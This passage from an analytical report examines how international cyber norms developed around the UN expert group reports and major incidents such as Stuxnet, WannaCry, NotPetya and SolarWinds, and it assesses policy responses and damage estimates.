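Russia then suggested an expert group, which became the first GGE. Its members, from 15 states, met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. By 2006, before the attacks on Estonia, the General Assembly had nevertheless decided to convene another group in 2009.

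The second group did agree. Estonia had joined it, the United States and Israel were members, and a Russian diplomat, Andrey Krutskikh, was the chair. UNIDIR notes that the attacks on Estonia and Georgia had by then drawn global attention, and that the new Obama administration was trying to "reset" relations with Russia. Participants in a workshop described in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues, 2020) remembered the members talking past each other until 2009. Either the attacks or the improved relations could explain the change. Both came between the failed group and the successful one, so the record cannot show how much each contributed.

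The experts finished their talks on 16 July 2010. The first widely read article about Stuxnet had appeared the day before, and the press did not connect the worm to Iran's centrifuges until the autumn. If Sanger's reporting is right, the American and Israeli governments knew about the attack on Natanz throughout the talks, although the experts they sent may not have.

### The reports of 2010, 2013 and 2015

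The table compares the three agreed texts, each titled *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2010, 2013 and 2015).

| | 2010 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | November 2009 to July 2010 | August 2012 to June 2013 | July 2014 to June 2015 |
| Public knowledge of Stuxnet | Almost none | Natanz as the target; press reports of US and Israeli authorship | The same |
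| Members | 15 states, including Estonia, Israel, Russia, China and the US | 15 states, including Estonia, Russia, China and the US | 20 states, including Estonia, Israel, Russia, China and the US |
| International law | Existing agreements contain relevant norms | International law applies, in particular the UN Charter | The same, with a list of principles such as sovereignty and non-intervention |
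| Critical infrastructure | States should discuss norms that would help protect it | States should cooperate on incidents that affect industrial control systems | States should not damage it in breach of international law |

The 2013 conclusion that international law applies was important because governments could no longer argue that cyberspace was lawless. The Charter's ban on force, for instance, covers a computer attack that amounts to force. But the experts did not say when an attack does, and UNIDIR notes that the 2015 group disappointed those who had hoped it would define an armed attack. Governments could therefore accept the 2013 conclusion and still disagree about whether Stuxnet was legal.

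The eleven norms of 2015 are voluntary and apply in peacetime. Under eight of them, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, exchange information to prosecute criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack, keep supply chains secure, and report software flaws. Under the other three, states should not attack another state's computer emergency response teams, knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, or conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure".

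Two qualifications weaken the last of these norms as an answer to Stuxnet. It covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts added that norms do not limit anything the law otherwise permits. A government that considers its operation lawful can therefore carry it out without breaching the norm. The norm also refers to infrastructure that provides "services to the public". This clearly describes a power grid or a hospital, but it may not describe a uranium plant that Iran's opponents suspected of serving a weapons programme. Each government may decide for itself which of its systems are critical.

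The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* credits the United States with getting its preferred norms on critical infrastructure into the UN report. Just Security, a US website on law and policy, reported that the United States had apparently proposed three norms to the group. A suspected creator of Stuxnet was therefore promoting a norm against damaging infrastructure. The wording suited the United States because it protected the civilian services on which the country depended heavily, while leaving room to argue that an operation like Stuxnet was still allowed.

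### Whether Stuxnet moved the text

Kazakova and colleagues list the 2015 report among the norms that arose from Stuxnet. They do not show that the negotiators had Stuxnet in mind, and most of the dates suggest they did not. The 2010 group called for talks on norms to protect critical infrastructure before it could have been reacting to public news of the worm. The General Assembly had already passed a resolution on protecting critical information infrastructure in its 2003–04 session, and the 2015 experts cited it in their norms. The Assembly set up the 2012 group to follow up the 2010 report and the 2014 group to study how to apply the 2013 conclusions.

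The 2013 report warned that the growing use of industrial control systems, the kind of equipment Stuxnet had attacked, opened new possibilities for disruption. The 2010 report does not mention these systems, and the change is the best evidence that Stuxnet had some influence. But the guidelines the 2013 group suggested for protecting such systems referred to disruption by "non-State actors", even though Stuxnet, the best-known attack on one, was by most accounts the work of two states. UNIDIR, which served as consultant to the groups, attributes the greater detail of the later reports largely to states' growing hostile use of networks, of which Stuxnet was presumably one example among many.

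The expert groups met in private and published no summaries of their discussions, so members may have talked about Natanz without any public record of it. On the available evidence, Stuxnet may have made the experts more worried about control systems, but the process, its participants and its focus on infrastructure were all in place before the worm became known.

### The US-China promise

The United States also wanted a norm against stealing trade secrets to benefit a country's own companies. Just Security lists it among the norms Washington was promoting in 2015, but it was apparently not one of the three that went to the UN group and is not among the eleven norms. Washington took it up with China directly.

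The US government had some leverage over China. In May 2014 US prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the summer of 2015, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, news leaked that the administration was preparing sanctions. On 25 September 2015 the two governments announced that neither would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

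The security company FireEye recorded a large fall in intrusions by Chinese groups by 2016. But the fall began in 2014, more than a year before the promise, so the criminal charges and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain part of it. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

The promise differs from the UN norms in who asked for it and what they could threaten. The United States accused China of a specific practice and could penalize it by restricting access to the American market. Iran had no comparable way to put pressure on the countries it blamed. The promise also required little of the United States, which maintained that it did not steal secrets for its own companies. But the threat of sanctions had to be constantly maintained, and the promise was in trouble three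 years later, when the United States and China were in a trade war.

### Applying the four tests

The Estonian case does fairly well on the test of cause. The attacks turned an existing proposal into a working centre within about a year and gave NATO a reason to write a policy. The centre has also lasted. It published an expanded second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* in 2017 and still runs exercises and training. The case does less well on the other two tests. Neither the centre nor the policy included Russia, which Estonia suspected of the attacks. NATO's offer of help was new, but it committed members only to assist one another and put no limit on what any of them could do to others. Estonia gained better-prepared allies, which was valuable, but it received no promise of restraint from potential attackers.

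Stuxnet fails the first test because it led to no agreement of its own. Kazakova and colleagues credit it with pushing Iran towards its July 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. This is doubtful, since Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium after the attack and was also under heavy sanctions. The deal limited Iran's nuclear work but did not restrict cyber operations against it.

The eleven norms are strongest on membership. The 2015 expert group included the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Iran had no seat in any of the expert groups up to 2017, but the General Assembly agreed by consensus that all members should be guided by the 2015 group's report, according to a United Nations (2021) draft for the later Open-Ended Working Group. The norms add little, since the main prohibition repeats what the law already forbids. The text has lasted, and UN negotiators were still building on it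 in 2021, even though the next expert group broke down in 2017. Compliance was a problem almost at once. Ruhl and colleagues note that Russia reportedly attacked Ukraine's critical infrastructure after its expert had joined the 2015 consensus.

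## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 to 2020

Two pieces of malicious software, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017, when the eleven UN norms were less than two years old. WannaCry struck on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. Between the two attacks, on 23 June, the UN expert group assigned to build on the norms broke up without agreeing on a report. Western governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The changes that followed came mostly from single governments or from Western allies acting together, and most grew out of work begun before either attack.

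### How WannaCry spread

The US National Security Agency had written EternalBlue, code that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over another machine on a network without a password. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Many organisations had still not installed the patch in May, when somebody combined EternalBlue with ransomware to create WannaCry, which spread from one unpatched machine to the next without anyone opening an email.

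Before locking a machine, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and it shut down if it got a reply. On the first evening of the outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins bought the address, and new infections stopped locking files.

In Britain, WannaCry hit the National Health Service (NHS) hardest, although the attack was not aimed at the health service. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that every infected NHS organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. In March and April, NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, had told the trusts that run English hospitals to patch their systems, but it could not force them to act. It had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed.

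WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts. It locked 34 of them out of devices, while the other 46 escaped infection but still had trouble, in some cases because they had shut down their email as a precaution. Wilkinson and colleagues wrongly write that over 34 percent of trusts found their files encrypted, since 34 percent is the share of trusts with any disruption. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally, so trusts did not know whom to tell. Some called the local police, and staff without email used WhatsApp.

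### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya began as a supply-chain attack. Krasznay's *Case Study* traces the first infections to MEDoc, one of the tax programs that the Ukrainian government had approved for companies. The attackers gained control of MEDoc's update server and by late April 2017 had put a back door into one of the updates. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day, they used it to release NotPetya, so the first victims were people who had followed the standard advice to install updates promptly.

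Inside a company's network, NotPetya used EternalBlue against unpatched machines. It also collected administrators' passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to enter others, so one unpatched machine could endanger a whole network. It then encrypted the hard disk and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The email address given to victims did not work, so nobody could pay to get their data back. The ransom note disguised a program that destroyed data and had no off switch.

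NotPetya's victims in Ukraine included banks, energy companies and Kyiv's main airport. It spread abroad through the networks of foreign companies with Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to direct cargo with pencil and paper and lost between $200 million and $300 million. NotPetya also hit the American drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft.

### How good the damage figures are

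The best-known figures for both attacks are rough. Wilkinson and colleagues took their count of 200,000 computers in 100 countries from the National Audit Office, but its investigation covered only the NHS in England, so the count must have come from another source. Ruhl and colleagues give 150 countries and losses of up to $4 billion, while Wilkinson and colleagues put the losses at around $8 billion.

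*Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018), by the Department of Health and Social Care, estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million. Nobody had collected cost data during the attack, and the department decided that asking every organisation afterwards would cost too much. It assumed that the NHS had lost 1 percent of a normal week's care, worth £19 million. It added £0.5 million for computer specialists during the attack, assuming that each of the 80 trusts needed five days of one specialist's time. The remaining £72 million, nearly four-fifths of the total, was a guess at the staff time needed to restore systems over the following weeks, based on the size of each organisation and how badly the attack had disrupted it. The estimate leaves out any harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

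The $10 billion damage estimate for NotPetya came from the White House. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker who also researches cyber conflict, tried to trace it in a 2026 article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative and could match only $4.9 billion to known victims. Merck accounted for $1.7 billion, the delivery company FedEx for $1 billion, Maersk for $300 million and Ukraine for up to $560 million.

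The Ukrainian figure is poorly supported. Johansmeyer, in *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, traces it to the finance minister, Oleksandr Danyliuk, who offered a loss of 0.5 percent of national income as the "boldest assumption". The true figure could be as low as $200 million.

Johansmeyer's own total is probably too low, because he assumes that companies which published no figure lost very little, and he counts only the companies that NotPetya hit directly. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, found that the disruption spread to those companies' customers and multiplied the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few other suppliers lost the most. NotPetya probably cost several billion dollars, but nobody has shown that it cost $10 billion.

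### The UN talks between the attacks

The UN Group of Governmental Experts that collapsed in 2017 had 25 members, including the United States, Russia, China, Estonia and Cuba. Its official report lists four sessions, the last in New York from 19 to 23 June. WannaCry struck five weeks before that session began, and NotPetya appeared four days after it ended. That autumn the group's chair, the German diplomat Karsten Geier, told a United Nations committee that the experts had not reached consensus.

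They disagreed about what a state may do after an attack. *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, published by the European Society of International Law, identifies paragraph 34 of the draft report as the problem. It dealt with self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law, which limits how states may fight and protects civilians in particular. Countermeasures are normally illegal acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law.

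Cuba rejected the text, as Russia and China reportedly did. Ruhl and colleagues write that Cuba and Russia especially opposed the idea that a state could answer a computer attack by other means, such as sanctions or force. Cuba argued that the text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of war and let governments that claimed to be victims punish others on their own authority. This was a reasonable worry for a small state, because only a few governments have the intelligence services to identify an attacker, and the rest have to take their word for it.

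The American expert Michele Markoff concluded in *Explanation of Position* (2017) that the states which refused to affirm these rules believed they were free to act in cyberspace without limits. Michael Schmitt, who had directed the work on the *Tallinn Manual*, and Liis Vihul called the refusal irresponsible in Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*. They had some grounds, since the 2015 report had already accepted the main principles of humanitarian law, and in 2017 some of the same governments would not name that body of law.

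WannaCry made the question that divided the experts harder to settle. No government had formally accused anyone when the last session opened. The United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December, and North Korea was not in the group. The weapon was partly American, so the United States was in a poor position to urge restraint on others. The remedy for WannaCry was a patch that already existed, and any government could tell its hospitals to install it without a treaty.

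After Chernobyl, negotiators agreed on a duty to warn and set aside the question of who was to blame. The experts of 2017 were arguing about that kind of question, namely what a state may do to another state it accuses of an attack. NotPetya came too late to influence them, but an earlier date probably would not have helped, because Russia would have been discussing the right to retaliate against an attack that several other members suspected it of carrying out.

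The disputed paragraph also mattered for NotPetya. The eleven norms apply in peacetime, but Russia and Ukraine had arguably been at war since 2014. Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, whose legal analysis Krasznay summarises, thought that humanitarian law should therefore apply to the attack. If so, and if the attackers meant to hit civilian targets such as the health system, NotPetya could have been a war crime. Outside an armed conflict, the law was less clear. Schmitt and Biller thought that NotPetya had violated Ukraine's sovereignty, because companies had to replace ruined computers, but they could not say whether it amounted to a use of force.

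### What followed, and how old it was

Governments and companies took many steps in the next few years. The table sets each against what already existed when WannaCry struck.

| Measure | Date | What existed before WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| New NHS security funding and inspections | From September 2017 | Two official reviews in July 2016 had called for better security |
| Published US rules on disclosing software flaws | November 2017 | US agencies had followed an unpublished version since 2010 |
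| Joint attribution of NotPetya to Russia | February 2018 | The US had accused foreign governments publicly since 2014, mostly alone |
| Cybersecurity Tech Accord | April 2018 | Microsoft had proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in February 2017 |
| Paris Call | November 2018 | Microsoft's proposal and the UN reports of 2013 and 2015 |
| Two rival UN groups | December 2018 | UN expert groups had met since 2004 |
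| EU cyber sanctions | Framework in May 2019, first use in July 2020 | EU governments had discussed a joint diplomatic response since 2016 |
| US charges over NotPetya | October 2020 | US prosecutors had charged Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 |

The attacks could still have had an effect despite these dates, because a proposal can sit unused until an incident wins it support, as the IAEA's guidelines did. But the dates mean that any effect was mostly on timing and support, and much less on ideas.

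### Changes at home

In July 2016 reviewers warned the UK health department that attacks could cut off the NHS's access to patient records, and told it to replace old operating systems. The department published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. It then moved much faster. It spent £61 million on local systems in 2017–18, promised another £150 million over three years, bought Windows 10 licences for the whole NHS and hired IBM to help run a national monitoring centre. Health inspectors began checking data security in September 2017, and by October 2018 all but one of the NHS trusts had made a board member responsible for it.

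One of the stronger legal powers came from an EU directive of 2016, which predated WannaCry. From May 2018, the regulations that put it into British law let the Department of Health and Social Care act against trusts that neglected their networks. The reforms continued after attention faded. The department's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2019) reports the creation that July of NHSX, a joint unit of the department and the health service to lead on technology.

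Wilkinson and colleagues think Britain's wider response worked because the crisis was small enough for experts to handle informally. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened the year before, had enough technical credibility to coordinate companies and hospitals. All of this strengthened national defences and probably did more for patients than any declaration.

The American change dealt more directly with the source of the problem. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws, because governments can lose control of them. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. This made public which agencies took part and what they were supposed to consider. But the rules still allowed secrecy and contained no commitments to other countries, including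 those EternalBlue had damaged.

Merck had about $1.4 billion of property cover, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war, which the policies excluded. Western governments had already called the attack a Russian military operation. The accusation had little effect on Russia, but it supported the insurers' case against Merck. A New Jersey court sided with Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told the insurers in its market to write explicit exclusions for major state-backed attacks into their cyber policies. Insurers thus responded to NotPetya with a clearer rule than governments did, although it only determines who bears the loss.

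### Allies accuse Russia together

On 15 and 16 February 2018, the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Lithuania, Estonia, Canada and Australia blamed Russia for NotPetya, and New Zealand, Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland supported them. Some American allies had backed the accusation against North Korea over WannaCry two months earlier, but the NotPetya statements involved more governments and closer coordination. Krasznay's claim that several countries had never before named an attacker together is therefore slightly too strong.

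The governments published little evidence. Krasznay notes that neither officials nor companies had found a "smoking gun" in the code, and assumes that the accusers relied on secret intelligence. Russia's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed the charge as groundless and part of a Russophobic campaign. A joint accusation could not force an admission, but it was harder to dismiss than one from Washington alone because the other governments had also staked their reputations on it.

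Germany, France, Italy and Poland all had victims, but none of them was among the twelve. Krasznay attributes the EU's silence to its members' complicated relations with Russia. On 19 June 2017, eight days before NotPetya, EU governments had agreed to develop a set of joint diplomatic responses to cyberattacks, but they did not add a legal framework for sanctions until May 2019. The framework lets them ban people from entering the EU, freeze their assets and forbid anyone in the EU to send them money. They first used it in July 2020, three years after WannaCry and NotPetya, when they listed six people and three organisations for those attacks and two other operations.

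The United States moved sooner because it already had the legal tools. In June 2018 it imposed sanctions on five Russian organisations and three individuals under a 2015 presidential order. That September it charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and the attack on Sony. The Cyber Escalation Atlas, an online catalogue of attacks, also lists the October 2020 charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The accused were unlikely to face trial unless they travelled to a country that would extradite them.

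### Weak punishment

A norm depends partly on the penalties for breaking it, and the penalties for these attacks were light. When Britain and the United States accused Russia, Fortune (2018) described their threats of retaliation as vague. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, argues that this was typical. Western leaders repeatedly called attacks intolerable, then expelled a few diplomats or froze a few bank accounts, so offenders were "sternly rebuked but only meekly punished". He blames the West's reliance on existing law, which allows strong responses to war but gives little guidance on serious harm short of war. The EU was also divided.

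Governments may have punished Russia in secret, but Kello says that no evidence of this had emerged in the fourteen years since the attacks on Estonia, and that a secret penalty would not warn anyone else. A former senior British official told him that when governments said nothing about a response, it was often because there had been none. At least one partial exception came in June 2019, when the press reported that the United States had broken into Russia's power grid, and President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said that attackers would "pay a price".

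Johansmeyer's simpler explanation is that governments did little because their losses were small. The damage was a tiny share of national income everywhere except Ukraine, and the losses that spread back to Russia, the attacker, did not deter it. He puts those losses at about $245 million, but he gets this figure by applying the losses of Maersk and Merck to two Russian companies and then choosing a fraction that he admits is arbitrary. If he is right, NotPetya was too small to change policy, and its reputation as the most destructive cyberattack in history mostly reflects how mild earlier attacks had been. But governments chose to call the attack reckless and promise consequences, which fits badly with his explanation.

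It is uncertain whether the penalties worked. In 2020, Krasznay thought that American retaliation seemed to be succeeding, because nobody had attributed another major attack to Russia since 2017. Within months, investigators discovered that suspected Russian hackers had entered a dozen or more US government departments through SolarWinds software. However, that was espionage rather than a destructive attack like NotPetya, and Kello himself accepts that states have been deterred from the most violent kinds of attack. Light penalties may have failed to stop espionage, which most governments practise, but still given Russia a further reason not to release another NotPetya. There is no way to test this.

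### Companies, the Paris Call and two UN groups

In February 2017, three months before WannaCry, Microsoft's Brad Smith called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in which governments would promise not to attack civilian systems. No government took up the idea of a treaty. Microsoft then pursued two weaker versions that were easier to agree on.

More than a hundred technology companies have signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord of April 2018. They promise to defend their customers everywhere, not to help governments attack innocent people and companies, to help others build their defences, and to work together. The accord does not bind states. Siemens and eight partners had started a similar initiative, the Charter of Trust, two months earlier.

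The second was the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 12 November 2018 with Microsoft's support. Its nine voluntary principles include protecting critical infrastructure, elections and the "public core" of the internet, meaning the basic systems that keep it running. Ruhl and colleagues trace several of these principles to the UN reports of 2013 and 2015 and to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an expert body that also began before the attacks, in early 2017. The Call opened with 67 countries, 358 companies and 139 civil society groups, and by January 2020 it had 76 countries and 631 companies.

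Most of the countries with the most capable hackers, including the United States, Russia, China and India, had not signed. The Chinese company Huawei had, which made some people doubt that signing meant much. Some participants in the workshop that Ruhl and colleagues describe thought the United States might have joined if it had had a say in the drafting. Russia and China probably disliked the Call's support for the Budapest Convention. The United States joined in 2021.

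Eggenschwiler (2020) writes in *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* that attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya spurred calls for restraint. This is plausible, and the attacks gave Smith and Macron vivid examples. But greater demand for rules did not produce a treaty.

The UN had no successor group for more than a year after the collapse of 2017. In December 2018 the General Assembly created two groups with nearly the same task. Russia proposed the Open-Ended Working Group, which it presented as more democratic than a closed committee, and the United States proposed another Group of Governmental Experts, with 25 members. American officials saw the open group as a place to teach other countries the existing norms, while Russia seemed to want to revise them. The open group's founding resolution did not mention the principles of humanitarian law that the earlier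 expert group had accepted in 2015.

Ruhl and colleagues attribute the split to the failure of 2017 and the rivalry between the two groups' sponsors, not to either attack. Participants in their workshop still saw some advantages in the split. Almost a hundred states took part in the open group's first formal meetings in September 2019, including many that had no seat in the discussion before, and that December the group also consulted companies and researchers. Both groups agreed on reports in 2021.

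### Whether WannaCry clarified the norms

Wilkinson and colleagues claim that WannaCry helped to clarify norms, but this fits badly with the fact that those norms date from 2015 and with their own finding that the attack produced minimal international governance. The claim could still be true in a narrower sense if worldwide criticism of the harm to the NHS made states more certain that an existing norm covered hospitals.

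Governments' statements show little sign of this. In the statements on NotPetya that Krasznay quotes, governments complain of recklessness, economic damage and disrespect for Ukrainian sovereignty. Australia mentions critical infrastructure, but none of them cites the UN norms. WannaCry is also an awkward case for a rule against targeting hospitals, because it targeted nobody in particular. The 2015 norm forbids activity that "intentionally" damages critical infrastructure, so a government that released a worm carelessly could say it had not intended the damage. A clarification prompted by WannaCry would have dealt with careless attacks, and the experts who met five weeks later produced no text. The 2021 UN reports did single out health services, but the pandemic and later attacks on hospitals explain the change better.

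Their explanation for the poor international result, that no institution was ready to act, also needs qualifying. A UN group containing the main cyber powers was about to hold its final session, but it had no role in handling incidents. It could not send experts, receive reports or ask a government for information, as the IAEA could after Chernobyl, and its members were already stuck on a different question.

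### How the measures score

The joint accusation of Russia is the clearest case of an incident causing cooperation, because it was a direct response to NotPetya and allies had barely tried joint accusations before. The practice has also lasted. In February 2020, many of the same governments jointly accused the GRU of a cyberattack on Georgia. But joint accusations by design exclude the accused states, and they don't commit any government to join the next one.

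EU sanctions are more clearly new, because a listing creates legal duties for every bank and business in the EU. WannaCry and NotPetya were one of several reasons for the sanctions, since work had begun earlier and Germany was also pressing for action over a 2015 attack on its parliament. The EU listed two Russian officers and a GRU unit for the parliament attack in October 2020, and its governments have since renewed the framework. However, each listing needs the consent of every member government, so the most reluctant one limits how strong the sanctions can be.

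The Tech Accord and the Paris Call are weak evidence that the attacks led to cooperation, because Microsoft's campaign began before the attacks. They are even weaker evidence of new commitments, because the principles for states mostly repeat what the UN experts had written. The Paris Call gained many members, but few of those able to carry out similar attacks. The open UN group included Russia, China, North Korea and the United States, but it was created because of the failed talks, and in 2020 its members had not yet agreed on anything new.

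## SolarWinds, ransomware and attacks on hospitals, 2020 to 2021

Between March 2020 and July 2021 governments faced three kinds of attack. Criminals locked hospital computers during the first wave of COVID-19, while spies targeted vaccine research. In December 2020 the United States discovered that intruders had used a software update from SolarWinds, a Texas company, to read government email. It later identified them as Russian intelligence officers. In May 2021 a ransomware gang caused the shutdown of a pipeline that carries much of the American East Coast's fuel. The United States responded to the spying with sanctions and new software rules. It responded to the ransomware by forming a coalition and holding talks with Moscow that lasted less than a year. The attacks on hospitals influenced two UN reports.

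### How the spies got in

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks and that therefore has wide access to them. Intruders had entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for the US Congress. They added a back door, hidden code that lets an outsider in, to a genuine version of Orion, which customers installed as a routine update from early 2020. The method resembled the 2017 attack on Ukraine's MEDoc tax program, but these intruders wanted to stay unnoticed. They succeeded until November 2020, when the security company FireEye detected a break-in on its own systems, which it then traced to Orion.

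SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers had received the update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The Justice Department found further activity by the attackers at only nine federal agencies and fewer than 100 other organisations, less than 1% of recipients. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, reported that the attackers had complete access to files and email there.

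The two figures differ because the operators pursued only the targets they wanted, since every extra break-in raised the risk of detection. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks and then reported which network it was on, which let them choose. The number of Orion customers is also an imperfect measure of the number of victims, because the attackers had other ways in.

### Why espionage broke no agreed norm

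Nearly all governments spy, and no treaty forbids it in general. Under the eleven UN norms of 2015, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, but the SolarWinds intruders copied information and, as far as anyone has shown, damaged nothing. Under the closest norm, states should take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". A back door in Orion fits that phrase well. But states are expected only to make an effort, and no government had accepted that the norm restrained its own intelligence service.

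Governments had mostly avoided promising restraint. The Internet Governance Forum's *Use of norms to foster trust and security* (2021) compared 36 international agreements on cyber norms. The two elements that appeared least often both concerned restraint in developing and using cyber capabilities, while general cooperation and human rights appeared most often. The study also examined nine major incidents, including SolarWinds, and concluded that existing norms would have helped to limit many of them. That is probably true of the norms on sharing information and fixing flaws, but it is harder to see which norm would have restrained the Russian government.

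At a briefing on 15 April 2021, a reporter asked why the United States was punishing Russia for something the United States also did. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), an official answered that the operation was unusually broad, that an intruder can move from spying to sabotage faster than a defender can react, and that private companies had to bear the cost of cleaning up. The first argument relied on the more than 16,000 systems that the attackers could have spied on or disrupted, though they had ignored almost all of them. The second would apply to most intrusions, including American ones. The third is the strongest, because thousands of organisations had to check their networks whether or not anyone had entered them. The official called the operation "reckless and unacceptable" but did not say that it broke a UN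 norm.

Shortly after the discovery, Chertoff, Reddy and Klimburg argued that SolarWinds showed why a cyber treaty would probably fail and that governments should enforce the norms they already had. All three had worked on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which had proposed a rule against tampering with products during their development if this could seriously harm the stability of cyberspace. That rule fits SolarWinds much better than anything the UN had agreed, but governments had never adopted it. Enforcing the existing norms would therefore have first required persuading states to read them more broadly.

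Another spying campaign came to light in March 2021, when Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The flaws put about 400,000 customers at risk. In July the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, and the EU and NATO issued supporting statements. The campaign was arguably more indiscriminate than SolarWinds, since it left openings on large numbers of servers that other criminals could use. Yet the United States announced no sanctions on China for it. The penalty seems to have depended at least as much on relations with the accused country as on what the hackers did.

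### What Washington did, and what was left by 2026

The United States formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the SolarWinds attack with high confidence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists the penalties, which included sanctions on six Russian technology companies, the expulsion of ten Russian officials, and a ban on American financial institutions buying new Russian government bonds directly from the issuer, though they could still buy them second-hand. The package also punished Russia for interfering in the 2020 US election, so nobody can say how severe the penalties for SolarWinds alone would have been. The sanctions order that President Biden signed as the package's legal basis proved more durable than the immediate penalties and became a main tool against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

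Australia and the EU backed the US accusation that Russia was behind the SolarWinds hack. The United States offered foreign officials a course on attributing cyberattacks and invited Britain, France, Denmark and Estonia to help plan a military cyber exercise. None of these steps committed any government to restraint in cyberspace.

The larger effort was at home. On 12 May 2021 Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required agencies to encrypt data, ask for a second proof of identity at login, keep better records of network activity, and buy software only from suppliers that followed secure methods. Officials had described most of these measures at the April briefing, three weeks before the pipeline attack, so SolarWinds is the better explanation for them. Officials also hoped the order would help other countries without a treaty, because foreign governments and companies use much of the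 same software and would benefit if suppliers improved their products to win American contracts.

To carry out the order, the US standards institute, NIST, published a framework for secure development, and from 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to collect a signed form from each supplier attesting that it followed key parts of the framework. Biden tried to tighten this in January 2025 with an order that would have made suppliers send evidence to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. In that order (Federal Register, 2025), he acknowledged that insecure software "remains a challenge". That June, President Trump removed the new process. Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity* notes that the older form remained in place. *Rapid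 Reaction*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says the most significant point is that Trump did not amend Executive Order 14028 itself.

The form remained mandatory for seven more months. In January 2026 OMB cancelled the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), calling it "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still use the form and the NIST framework. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes this as a shift from uniform rules to a separate approach for each agency. Not all of the industry had wanted relief. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, speaking for the software security association SAFECode, wrote that the association had not found the form especially burdensome and had mainly objected that it covered too little.

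The 2021 order also created a board to investigate major cyber incidents, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. By 2026 the order had not been revoked, and agencies were unlikely to undo the technical improvements they had made, but the rule aimed most directly at preventing another SolarWinds had become optional. That change weakened the hoped-for benefit to foreign customers, who had no grounds for complaint because the United States had promised them nothing.

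### Colonial Pipeline and the talks with Moscow

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. The company closed the pipeline as a precaution for about five days, and drivers emptied filling stations across the south-east. Colonial paid the gang, DarkSide, 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, and the US government recovered most of the coins a month later. Regulators soon ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks, and in 2022 Congress passed a law extending reporting duties to other critical infrastructure.

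The US government believed that DarkSide's members lived in Russia, but it did not accuse the Russian government of directing them. This made the attack easier for the two governments to discuss than SolarWinds. Washington could ask Moscow to police its own territory, as the 2015 norms already recommended, and Moscow could agree without admitting anything, as it had when it accepted the duty to warn in 1986.

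Biden and President Vladimir Putin met in Geneva on 16 June. Biden had proposed the meeting in April, before the pipeline attack and in the same week as the SolarWinds sanctions, but the attack moved ransomware close to the top of the agenda. Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack, and the two governments agreed that their experts would discuss the subject.

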